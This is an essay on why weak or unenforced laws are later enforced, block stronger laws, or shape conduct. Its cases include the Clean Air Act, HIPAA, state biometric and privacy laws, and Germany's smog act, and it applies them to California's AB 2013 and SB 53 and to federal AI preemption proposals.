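Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* follows the section through four presidencies. Under Nixon and Ford, EPA set standards for asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride. The first three standards became final only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, won a court order, and EPA issued the fourth under constant legal pressure. Carter's EPA listed three more pollutants, proposed standards for one and finished none. Under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first EPA administrator, the agency went two years without listing a pollutant or proposing a standard.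 By 1990 EPA had listed eight substances and set standards for seven (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*).

Congress rewrote the section that year. The new text named 189 pollutants, so EPA no longer chose whether to start regulating. EPA now had to base its limits mainly on what technology could achieve rather than on health, and existing plants in most industries had to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. EPA had to set standards for at least 40 categories of industrial source within two years and for all of them within ten.

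The problem had also become easier to see. In 1989, as a 1986 law required, EPA published the first Toxic Release Inventory, a national list of companies' emissions. Until then, many observers had thought of these chemicals mainly as a danger to factory workers. Garrett and Winner credit the inventory with increasing public pressure for regulation.

The new programme proved more effective than the old one, though Wichers and colleagues had warned that it might not. By 2004 EPA had issued 96 standards covering 174 categories of source, but many came late. The fixed deadlines also gave outsiders clear grounds to sue. When EPA delayed again under President George W. Bush, the environmental law group Earthjustice took it to court, arguing that Congress had set strict deadlines because the agency had already stalled for twenty years.

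### Whether impossible demands help

In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the law professor John Dwyer blamed the failure of the old section 112 on its strictness. He argued that legislators gained by voting for health and against "trading lives for dollars", and left EPA with a standard that nobody could apply literally. EPA could shut down industries, break the law openly or avoid listing pollutants, and it mostly avoided listing them. The real decisions about cost then happened out of public view. Dwyer used "symbolic" for laws with unattainable goals, which differs slightly from Newig's definition.

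Graham had made a similar argument five years earlier, describing the EPA's staff as reasonably well-intentioned people responding to a badly designed statute. Even the agency's critics seemed to accept part of this. According to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, environmental groups were willing to accept standards based on the best available technology if the EPA listed more chemicals.

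Giovinazzo replied in *Defending Overstatement* that Congress overstated duties in the Clean Air Act on purpose. Legislators knew that industry would call every rule too expensive, the science uncertain and the deadlines too short, and that a reluctant agency would readily agree. Ruling out those excuses in the statute commits the government in advance. The agency has to act, but when it does, courts give it a lot of freedom over the details.

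The best example is section 109 of the same act, which requires EPA to set limits on common air pollutants, such as ozone, that protect health, without considering cost. For a pollutant with no safe level, that should mean a limit of zero, which is absurd. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court still held unanimously that EPA could not consider cost. A lower court then accepted EPA's limits, which were well above zero, after the agency explained that the harm below them was uncertain. Giovinazzo thinks EPA must have considered cost without admitting it, and that this is how the system is supposed to work.

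Giovinazzo also points out that emissions of the six pollutants regulated this way fell by 48% between 1970 and 2002 while the economy grew by 164%. In 2002, though, 146 million Americans still lived in places that failed at least one of the limits. The act also contained many ordinary technical requirements, including limits on car exhaust, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the impossible wording.

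Dwyer and Giovinazzo are each more convincing about a different section, seemingly because the strict duty begins at a different point in each. EPA already had a list of common pollutants under section 109 and had to review the limits every five years. Under section 112 the strict duty began only after EPA chose to list a pollutant, so a nervous agency could avoid the duty by not listing it, and the stricter the duty, the more reason the agency had to do so.

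Strictness can't explain everything, since Gorsuch's EPA showed little interest in regulating. But Carter's EPA was much more supportive of regulation and also finished no standards, which fits Dwyer's account better. The 1990 rewrite doesn't settle the matter, because Congress removed the choice about listing and the impossible standard at once.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is a good test of Giovinazzo's argument, published the year before. Campaigners had asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, citing uncertain science among other reasons, and an appeals court upheld the refusal 2 to 1. The Supreme Court reversed 5 to 4, holding that greenhouse gases fit the act's broad definition of an air pollutant and that EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected to the statute.

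The strict wording did prevent the excuse, as Giovinazzo had hoped, but the reluctant agency still hadn't issued a rule when the Bush administration left office 21 months later. Obama's EPA found in December 2009 that the gases endanger the public, and issued the first car standards in 2010, eleven years after the petition. Trump's EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, and opponents went to court again. The statute forced officials to give an answer, but which answer they gave depended heavily on who was president.

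An AI law could easily repeat section 112's design by letting an agency decide which models are dangerous and then requiring those models to be free of serious risk. An agency that expected a lawsuit over every designation might not designate any.

### Amendment: medical privacy

The medical privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 became binding on most hospitals, doctors and insurers in April 2003. The Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department was responsible for enforcing it, but fines were small, capped at $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated breaches of the same requirement. Patients couldn't sue under the act. In the first three years the office received more than 19,000 complaints and imposed no fines, preferring to ask for voluntary corrections.

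Congress strengthened the law in February 2009 through the HITECH Act. The top fines rose to $50,000 per violation and $1.5 million a year. Hospitals and insurers now had to tell patients when their records leaked, state attorneys general could sue, and money from fines went back into enforcement. Connecticut's attorney general sued the insurer Health Net within a year. In February 2011 the federal office announced its first civil fine, $4.3 million against Cignet Health, which had refused 41 patients access to their own records. The insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 after hackers stole data on almost 79 million people.

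Complaints about HIPAA's small fines probably weren't enough to get Congress to strengthen the law. The changes came in HITECH, part of an economic stimulus bill that spent billions on electronic medical records, so members had a new reason to want patients to trust those records. Anyone hoping for an amendment to a weak AI law should look for a larger bill that has to pass anyway and makes the law's weakness embarrassing.

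### Private suits and an active official

Illinois, Texas and Washington regulate companies' use of fingerprints, face scans and similar biometric data, requiring notice and, in most cases, consent. Illinois lets people sue a company that violates their rights under the law for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In Texas and Washington only the attorney general can enforce the law.

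The Illinois law took effect in October 2008, and people largely ignored it for more than six years. By then Facebook was suggesting names for faces in users' photographs, employers had bought fingerprint clocks, and lawyers had noticed that the statute applied to both. The first suits against Facebook came in 2015. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the mother of a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint a Six Flags amusement park had taken for a season pass, holding that she didn't have to show he had suffered any further harm. Hundreds of suits followed. Facebook settled for $650 million, which gave claimants roughly $400 each, and Google settled a similar case for $100 million.

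The sums then became hard to defend. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The parties later settled for $75 million. In 2023 the state Supreme Court ruled in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

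An employee who scans a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years produces 2,500 scans, or $2.5 million at the lower rate of $1,000 per scan. The court suggested that legislators clarify the law, and in August 2024 they did, limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. The same employee could now recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless. That is still real enforcement, but legislators reduced the liability only after companies had faced absurdly large amounts.

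Texas's law has been in force in its present form since April 2009 and carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No attorney general used it until Ken Paxton sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in February 2022. Paxton had held the office for seven years and faced a contested primary two weeks later. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to end several Texas privacy cases, one of which involved biometric data.

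| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2008 | April 2009 | July 2017 |
| Who can sue | People affected | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, plus legal fees | Up to $25,000 | Up to $7,500 |
| Time to first known case | About 6½ years | Almost 13 years | None known after 9 years |
| Largest recovery | $650 million (Facebook) | $1.4 billion (Meta) | None known |
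| Who gets the money | Claimants and their lawyers | The state | The state |
| Later change | One recovery per person, 2024 | Exemption for much AI training, 2026 | Separate health-data law with private suits, 2023 |

Three states are too few to show that private suits work faster and attorneys general recover more, and their cases weren't independent. Facebook's Illinois settlement won final approval a year before Paxton sued, so Texas officials already knew that a court had taken similar claims against the same product seriously. Washington's law also excludes data generated from photographs, which rules out the kind of case that made the Illinois and Texas laws famous. Even a more active attorney general there would have had fewer claims to bring.

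The comparison shows that a public enforcer can leave a law unused for more than a decade and then use it very effectively without any change in the penalty. Companies that had treated the Texas law as dead were wrong. Enforcement in Illinois did not depend on a public official deciding to act, because plaintiffs' lawyers earned fees from each successful case.

### Conditions that recur

The best sign that an unenforced law will later be enforced is that it imposes a definite duty. NEPA is close to a natural experiment, since Congress passed its two main sections together. Judges enforced section 102 because they could tell whether an agency had written the statement it requires. Section 101 tells agencies to use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, and judges mostly left that to the agencies because they couldn't tell whether an agency had complied. The biometric laws are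 similarly concrete, because judges can tell whether a company asked for consent.

Somebody also needs the legal right to bring a case. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), about a ski resort planned for the Mineral King valley in California, the Supreme Court held that a general interest in protecting nature wasn't enough. The club had to show that the resort would harm its members who used the valley. This kind of harm is usually easy to show when a project threatens a particular place, but much harder when a company fails to publish something, because no reader has clearly lost anything.

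The person who can sue has to be able to see the breach. Workers know about a fingerprint clock, and Facebook users could see the suggested names. Toxic emissions were mostly invisible until the 1989 inventory, and patients usually couldn't know that a hospital had lost their records until the 2009 amendment required the hospital to tell them. In the last two cases, a duty to disclose information helped make other duties enforceable.

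Finally, someone must want to sue. Paxton could expect publicity, and the lawyers in Illinois could expect fees. Public-interest groups, whose members and donors want such suits, brought 45 of the 88 NEPA cases filed in 2012, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *2012 NEPA Litigation Survey*. Where a statute allows no private suits, the important motive is an official's ambition.

### Laws that stayed unenforced

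These conditions come from famous cases, and people take an interest in dormant laws mainly when somebody revives them, so revival looks more common than it is.

Suppose a state has 100 laws without working enforcement, and eight of them, all with definite duties, are later enforced. These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have counted the real ones. Someone who studied only those eight would find a definite duty every time. But if 40 of the other 92 laws also have definite duties, only 8 of the 48 laws with definite duties were ever enforced, or about 17%. That is about twice the 8% rate for all 100 laws, but most laws with definite duties still go unenforced.

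Most accounts omit laws such as the Employment Act of 1946. It was the model for NEPA but had no equivalent of NEPA's section 102, and no court has ever ordered the government to reduce unemployment under it. Most also omit Norway's Housemaid Act, since the follow-up survey six years later found little improvement.

Some laws have stayed unused despite meeting several of the conditions. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. It has a penalty and an enforcer, and people often publicly accuse politicians of breaking it. Prosecutors have obtained two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions.

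A right to sue isn't always enough either, because its effect can depend on what judges count as an injury. A California law in force since 2005 lets customers ask businesses who has received their personal information, and lets injured customers sue. In 2013 a state appeals court rejected a claim from a website user who had never made such a request, because the missing notice hadn't injured him. In Illinois, by contrast, the mother in the Six Flags case had a very similar right to sue and didn't need to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

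Lawyers sometimes sue under a different law instead. The Illinois act on AI video interviews names no enforcer and gives applicants no right to sue. In 2022, job applicants sued HireVue, which makes interview software, for analysing their faces. They used the state's older biometric law, which gave them that right, and the AI act remained unused.

### Applying the conditions to AB 2013

California's training-data law meets some of the conditions, and the answer depends on which breach is at issue.

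| Question | Answer for AB 2013 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty definite? | Yes, if a developer posts nothing; doubtful, if it posts something vague | A court ruling on what a "high-level" summary must contain |
| Does the duty depend on an agency acting first? | No | Nothing likely |
| Who can sue? | Nobody under the act itself; public prosecutors, and some private plaintiffs, through the Unfair Competition Law | An amendment that names an enforcer or lets people sue |
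| Can outsiders see a breach? | A missing summary, yes; a false one, rarely | A leak, a whistleblower, or evidence from another lawsuit |
| Does anyone gain by suing? | An elected prosecutor gets publicity; the money is uncertain | A large settlement in a similar case, or an election |
| Is an amendment likely? | The 2025 re-enactment added no enforcer | A scandal over training data, or a larger AI bill |

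The attorney general, district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can all seek civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can sue only if the breach cost them money or property, and they can't recover damages. A photographer who only wants to know whether a developer used her pictures probably couldn't show such a loss. A business that paid for an AI service because of a false summary would have a better argument.

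If a court counted one violation for each of ten models without a summary, the law's cap of $2,500 per violation would allow a penalty of $25,000, less than the case would cost to bring. If it counted one for each of a million Californian users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judging by the Illinois cases, a prosecutor would probably argue for something close to $2.5 billion and settle for far less. Suits under the Unfair Competition Law can cover violations up to four years old, so a developer that met no objection in 2026 can't assume it is safe.

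A false summary is harder to prove, but copyright litigation may help. Authors suing Anthropic learned through the lawsuit that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. If a developer's published summary conflicted with evidence that copyright plaintiffs had already obtained, a prosecutor wouldn't need the power to inspect the training data.

The nearest precedent for AB 2013 is California's law against undisclosed bots, in force since July 2019. That law also names no enforcer and relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and it has produced no well-known state case. AB 2013 is more likely to be enforced because its duty is clearer and its potential defendants are far more prominent. The most plausible suit is against a company that posts no summary at all, while one that posts two vague paragraphs may never be challenged.

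## Judging whether a weak law will block a stronger one

A weak law can block a stronger one in three ways. It can satisfy the public, so that pressure for a stronger law fades. It can legally override stricter laws. Or legislators elsewhere can copy its text, including its weaknesses. Showing that a weak law blocked a stronger one requires estimating what legislators would have done without it. People who blame a weak law for the failure of a better bill often skip this step, but the bill may never have had the votes to pass.

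### Relieving public pressure

Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995 is Newig's main example of symbolic legislation. On hot days, sunlight turns exhaust gases into ozone, which irritates the eyes and lungs. By the early 1990s, most Germans told pollsters they would accept limits on driving to reduce ozone. In a poll published in May 1993, 72% favoured banning traffic in cities once ozone passed a set limit, and 22% opposed it. A year later, 86% supported speed limits during summer smog and 70% supported a driving ban.

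The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits, because it didn't want a precedent for a general limit on German motorways. The state of Hesse introduced them anyway in July 1993. When ozone reached 240 micrograms per cubic metre, drivers had to slow to 90 km/h on motorways and 80 km/h on other roads. Hesse lowered the threshold to 215 micrograms a year later, and the limits applied three times that summer. In *Bodennahes Ozon*, a 1997 study for Greenpeace, Teufel, Arnold and colleagues credit pressure from Hesse with getting the federal government to propose a national law.

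The federal act was weak because of the conditions on its driving ban. It used a ban instead of speed limits, which sounds stricter, and it named an authority to impose fines. But the ban applied only if ozone reached 240 micrograms at three monitoring stations between 50 and 250 km apart and forecasters expected the same the next day. It exempted low-emission cars and commuters with no reasonable alternative, and local authorities could exempt other groups.

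Opposition parties asked for speed limits and fewer exemptions. According to a Bundestag committee report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit* (1995), the governing parties answered that speed limits would have a negligible effect on ozone. The Social Democrats said the limits would cut ozone peaks by 17%, but even the Greens, who wanted them, conceded that the experts didn't expect much effect. The stronger law that Germany failed to get might therefore have been only a little more effective.

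Teufel and colleagues applied the act's conditions to measurements from 1990 to 1995. Ozone had passed 240 micrograms 496 times in those years, but the ban would have applied on only one day, in two states. It would have reduced ozone above the EU's health limit by about 0.04%. Greenpeace wanted a stricter law and had an interest in that result, but later events supported the calculation. The first ban came on 12 August 1998 and had no effect because there were so many exemptions, according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper.

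Press coverage of ozone fell abruptly after the act passed. Newig measured this mainly in *die tageszeitung*, a left-wing daily with an early searchable archive, and found the same pattern in the other big national papers. Public interest might have faded even without the act. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that interest in a problem surges and then fades as people learn what a solution would cost. Newig, who also modelled these swings in *Public Attention, Political Action* (2004), answers that attention to environmental problems normally declines much more smoothly. The weather is harder to rule out as a cause. The summer of 1996 was cooler than the two before it, so there was less smog to report.

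Newig compares the act with Germany's 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants, which the government issued when Germans feared that acid rain was killing their forests. The ordinance strictly limited power stations' emissions, and operators installed equipment to meet the limits. By the early 1990s West German power stations emitted less than a quarter as much sulphur dioxide as a decade earlier. Both measures were responses to strong public concern, but only the ordinance did much about its cause.

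In *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung*, Newig (2003) expects symbolic laws where a problem is complex, the people who must obey are numerous and varied, and the costs of regulation exceed its benefits. The 1983 ordinance applied to a limited number of power stations, and forest owners and farmers were organised enough to demand it. An effective smog law would have inconvenienced millions of drivers, although many of them had just told pollsters that they wanted one. On this reasoning, a law for a handful of frontier developers has better prospects than one for every employer that uses a hiring tool.

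The gap between what drivers told pollsters and what they accepted led Newig to the idea of self-deception. Anyone could read the conditions for the ban. But a driver who believed in the act could feel that the country was dealing with smog and still drive to work, while a driver who looked closely would have faced an unpleasant choice. However, ordinary ignorance produces the same behaviour, since few people read air-quality law. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because people can support a speed limit in a survey without giving anything up.

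The case is much better evidence that public pressure fell than that the act kept Germany from getting a stronger law. The Social Democrats and Greens tried to tighten the act in 1996, but the coalition that had passed it voted them down. The Social Democrats and Greens took power in 1998, and the act was due to expire at the end of 1999, so they had a chance to write a stricter law. Lernhelfer, a German school encyclopedia, describes a revision of the act prompted by the view that its thresholds were too high. Newspapers wrote less about the subject, but the act hadn't closed it for good.

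Experiments can isolate whether voluntary action by companies reduces demand for government rules, which a case study can't. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often ask for environmental regulation. Respondents learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and said what they wanted government to do. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, including the activists, less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

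In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that offering people a green-energy nudge reduced their support for a carbon tax. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them or changing prices much, and this one enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The effect appeared across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. The researchers attribute it to false hope that the problem can be solved cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the tax's cost, the effect disappeared and support for the nudge didn't fall.

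Neither team tested a weak statute, and both measured people's opinions soon after they read about a policy, not what they campaigned for a year later. Still, the result on industry-wide participation is uncomfortable for supporters of California's SB 53, because a mild law that binds every frontier developer looks a lot like a voluntary programme that they have all joined. The nudge experiments suggest that a weak law's own supporters could take the simple precaution of saying plainly how little it does.

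### Overriding stricter laws

Displacement is the easiest of the three to check, because the answer is in a statute or a court ruling.

In September 2003 California enacted a law against unsolicited commercial email, due to take effect on 1 January 2004. It would have required marketers to get a recipient's consent and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, to take effect on the same day as California's law. The federal act lets a company email anyone until that person opts out, provided the message is honest about its origin and offers a working way to unsubscribe. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under it, but recipients can't.

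The CAN-SPAM Act also overrode every state law that expressly regulated commercial email, except where the law prohibited falsity or deception. California's consent rule never took effect, and spam laws in dozens of other states lost much of their force. Direct marketers, who had once resisted federal legislation, now supported it.

Security companies estimated that spam made up more than half of all email when Congress acted and nearly nine-tenths by 2009. California's law might not have done better, since much spam came from criminals abroad who would have ignored it too. The loss from blocking it is clearer for ordinary marketing, because established retailers would have had to ask permission or risk lawsuits.

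The exception for deception proved useful. People were still suing under the state laws it preserved more than twenty years after Congress overrode most state spam law. Washington State lets recipients claim $500 for an email with a misleading subject line. In 2025, the state's Supreme Court held in a case against the clothing retailer Old Navy that the law covers false claims about when a sale will end.

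A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The medical privacy rule under HIPAA is a floor, so states may give patients more protection. CAN-SPAM is mostly a ceiling. A savings clause, which preserves some state law, normally signals a floor but doesn't guarantee one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag, although the federal car safety act contained a savings clause. The Court held that the claim would have interfered with federal regulators' deliberate decision to let manufacturers choose among safety devices.

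Congress has not so far overridden state AI laws in general. A ten-year moratorium that passed the House in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing many of their AI laws, without setting federal rules to replace them. Senators tried to save it by tying it to broadband money and then by negotiating a five-year version with more exceptions. That deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to lose.

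After another attempt failed that autumn, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that relied on powers the administration already had. It created the task force that challenges state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened some of those states' broadband funding. It also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their own rules could override state law. A president can't displace a state statute by order, since that takes an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move of this kind since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

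In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating AI development at all. States would keep their general laws, their child-protection laws and control over their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Of the recent proposals, this one comes closest to the CAN-SPAM pattern of broadly displacing state law in return for fairly light federal duties.

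In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours despite Trahan's part in it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

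Whether that draft is weak depends on which state law it would displace. California and New York require no audits and Illinois requires one a year, so the federal draft is stronger than any of them on audits. But GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws "related to AI development", which could include California's AB 2013 on training data. Colorado's law concerns how employers and lenders use AI, so it might survive. Judging the draft requires comparing each state duty with its federal replacement, because a bill can raise the standard on one subject and remove it on another.

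Whether a weak law's ban on stronger rules has an expiry date also matters. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require strong health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The next year Congress required a mild warning on packets and barred states and the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. When that bar was about to expire, regulators and states threatened to act, and Congress passed a tougher law that banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The mild law had delayed stronger rules by about five years, but its expiry date helped to bring them about. The tougher law also permanently restricted state regulation of cigarette advertising.

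Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible. That may increase the risk that federal law will displace state laws. The Senate soundly rejected a bill that only banned state laws, but a bill with real federal duties could attract votes from both parties, and companies will probably ask for preemption in exchange for their support.

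States also block their own cities' laws. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Becoming the template

Legislators short of time often start from another state's statute. If that statute is weak, its gaps can spread without any legal displacement.

State privacy law is the clearest example. In 2019 Washington State's legislature began considering a privacy bill, supported by Microsoft, that would have given people rights to see, correct and delete data about them and left enforcement to the attorney general. The bill failed year after year, largely because some legislators insisted on a private right of action. Virginia passed a law closely based on it in early 2021 after very little debate. In November 2021, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and that one of its lobbyists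 had given it to the sponsor.

Virginia's law does not allow private suits and gives companies a permanent 30-day cure period. Other legislatures copied its structure. By the end of 2025, nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, and only California's let consumers sue, and only after certain data breaches.

Some states have made their laws stricter than the template they copied. Colorado and Connecticut let their cure periods expire. Maryland's 2024 law limits the data companies may collect and bans the sale of sensitive data. But no state that started from this template has allowed private suits, the feature companies fought hardest.

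Vermont shows how a template can work against a stronger bill. In 2024 its legislature passed a privacy bill that let people sue some large companies. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, objecting that the right to sue would make Vermont a national outlier. He could make that objection because few other states allowed such suits. The state Senate failed to override the veto.

Washington State's legislators never passed the privacy bill that became a model for other states. In 2023 they passed a narrower law on health data that, unlike that bill, allows private suits. This stronger law may not have depended on refusing the weaker one. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion the year before, which made the privacy of health data urgent for Washington's Democratic majority. Nevada had no comprehensive privacy law either, but it passed a similar health-data law that year without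 private suits.

New York and Illinois have both copied SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable theft of model weights into their own frontier AI laws. But Illinois also added audits, so legislators who borrow a text don't always accept its limits.

### When a weak law leads to a stronger one

A weak law could just as plausibly help a stronger one pass. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law changes the politics of later laws. A weak act can give some officials the job of understanding an industry, and those officials may then ask for more power. Companies hire compliance staff, and auditors and consultants gain a business to protect. Companies that have paid to comply may support a stricter rule, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Illinois. Reports and published data also give journalists and legislators something specific to be angry about, as the Toxics Release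 Inventory did before Congress rewrote the rules on toxic air pollutants in 1990.

Evidence from climate policy points the opposite way from the nudge experiments. Jonas Meckling and colleagues, in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), found that governments that put a price on carbon had usually supported renewable energy first. They argue that subsidies created companies and workers with an interest in stricter climate policy. Both findings can be true, because a mild measure may reduce voters' support for a tax in the short run while slowly building an industry that lobbies for one. The comparison across governments isn't an experiment, though, and places that care more about the climate would probably adopt both policies anyway.

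California's privacy law is the best-known American case. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a ballot measure that would have let consumers sue companies for violations. It had more than 600,000 signatures by 2018. Legislators offered to pass a privacy act if he withdrew the measure. They passed the act with no votes against on 28 June, the last day he could withdraw. The act let consumers sue only over data breaches. It left other violations to the attorney general and gave companies 30 days to fix them.

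In 2019 the attorney general backed a bill to let consumers sue over any violation, but it failed in committee. Business groups pressed for amendments to narrow the act. Mactaggart returned to the ballot in November 2020 with Proposition 24, which won 56% of the vote. It created a dedicated privacy agency with at least $10 million a year, ended the automatic cure period and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. In 2025 the agency fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million.

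The 2018 act therefore blocked one form of stronger enforcement and helped lead to another. It replaced a ballot measure that would have allowed broad private suits, which Californians still can't bring. Two years later, Proposition 24 gave them an agency that no other state has. Some campaigners thought even that was too small a step, and the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates opposed the proposition.

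It is also unclear how much the first act helped produce the second. It gave Mactaggart something concrete to defend, and companies had already built systems to comply. But having a wealthy campaigner in a state where voters can pass laws directly may have been decisive. New York and Virginia have no such procedure, and Illinois allows it only for a narrow kind of constitutional amendment. Supporters of a weak AI law in those states can't count on a ballot measure to strengthen it later.

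### Evidence that separates the two

Some of the useful evidence is in the text on the day a law passes. The rest takes a few years to appear.

| Question | Suggests a stepping stone | Suggests a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Was a stronger bill close to passing? | No, it had failed or had few votes | Yes, and its supporters gave it up for this one |
| What happens to stricter laws? | A savings clause keeps them | The law overrides them, with no end date |
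| Does the law produce information? | Regular public reports, incident data, audits | Nothing that outsiders can use |
| Who now has a reason to defend or extend it? | An agency with staff, auditors, companies already complying | Nobody with a budget or a business at stake |
| What do opponents say about the next bill? | They argue about its details | They say the existing law already covers the problem |
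| What do campaigners do afterwards? | They return with amendments and keep their funding | They move to other subjects |
| What happens in other states? | They copy the law and add to it | They copy its gaps, and governors call stronger bills outliers |

The first question, whether a stronger law had a real chance of passing, deserves the most weight, because a weak law can't block one that would have failed anyway. Draft bills, committee votes and vetoes usually show whether it had that chance. The most persuasive comparison follows similar states for several years, some that passed the weak law and some that refused it. Privacy law allows a rough version of this comparison, but Washington's health-data law is only one case on one side of it.

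Opponents' arguments are quick to collect but easy to misread. A lobbyist who says existing law is enough may have said the same before the weak law passed. This argument is better evidence that the weak law is blocking a stronger one if legislators who once supported a stronger bill start making it.

Falling press attention is ambiguous too. According to Newig's book, public debate should return when better solutions appear and end for good when the problem goes away. A quiet year after a statute passes is therefore weak evidence of blocking, especially for AI, where news can break suddenly. The evidence would be much stronger if a serious incident revived the debate and legislators still refused to add anything because they had already acted.

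On these tests, AB 2013 gives a stronger law little to build on. It creates no agency, report or audit, so the constituency for strengthening it consists mostly of people who already wanted a stronger law, such as artists and publishers. It also overrides nothing, and there is no record of California giving up a stronger training-data bill to get it. SB 53 produces incident reports and yearly recommendations to the legislature, and Illinois passed a stronger version within a year of SB 53's signing. But California legislators did give up something stronger that had advanced far, because SB 53 included audits until its last weeks as a bill. No follow-up bill has yet restored them.

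## Judging whether a law can change conduct without sanctions

Some companies will probably obey a law like AB 2013 even if no prosecutor ever enforces it. Lawyers and economists have proposed several reasons why people obey unenforced laws, and each reason applies to some duties but not others. The best evidence comes from voters, students and drivers, and companies subject to an AI statute may not behave the same way.

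### Shared expectations

McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, imagines two drivers heading towards each other in a country with no custom about which side of the road to use. They lose nothing if both keep left or both keep right. If they choose differently, they risk a head-on crash, which has a payoff of −20 for each driver.

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
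|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 keeps left | 0, 0 | −20, −20 |
| Driver 1 keeps right | −20, −20 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the first driver's estimate of the chance that the other will keep left. Then:

expected payoff from keeping left = −20 × (1 − p)

expected payoff from keeping right = −20 × p

Keeping left is better for a driver whenever p, her estimate of the probability that the other driver will keep left, is above one half. With no custom, p is 0.5 and both choices are worth −10. Now suppose the government announces that drivers should keep left, and everyone knows it never punishes people who ignore its announcements. If the announcement raises p only to 0.6, keeping left is worth −8 and keeping right −12, so she keeps left. The other driver reasons the same way, so both keep left without needing to respect or fear the government.

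The economist Thomas Schelling called a solution that stands out in this way a focal point. When he asked people where they would meet someone in New York without arranging a place, more than half chose Grand Central Station. A suggestion from outside can also create a focal point. In one experiment that McAdams cites, players had to match each other's choice among three equally good options, and the share who succeeded rose from 40% to 98% once the experimenters recommended one.

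Most legal duties are harder than choosing a side of the road. McAdams makes the more ambitious claim that an unenforced law can also settle conflicts, provided both sides want to avoid a fight. For example, a smoker and a non-smoker in a waiting room can each insist or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both give way, they compromise and each gets 1. If both insist, they have a row and each gets −2. If p is the chance that the other person gives way, then giving way is worth p on average and insisting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. Insisting is therefore the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

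A smoker who thinks that 80% of non-smokers will put up with the smoke has an expected payoff of 1.2 from lighting up and 0.8 from holding back. If a ban that nobody enforces lowers that estimate to 50%, the payoffs fall to 0 for lighting up and 0.5 for holding back. The smoker then holds back because non-smokers seem more likely to complain.

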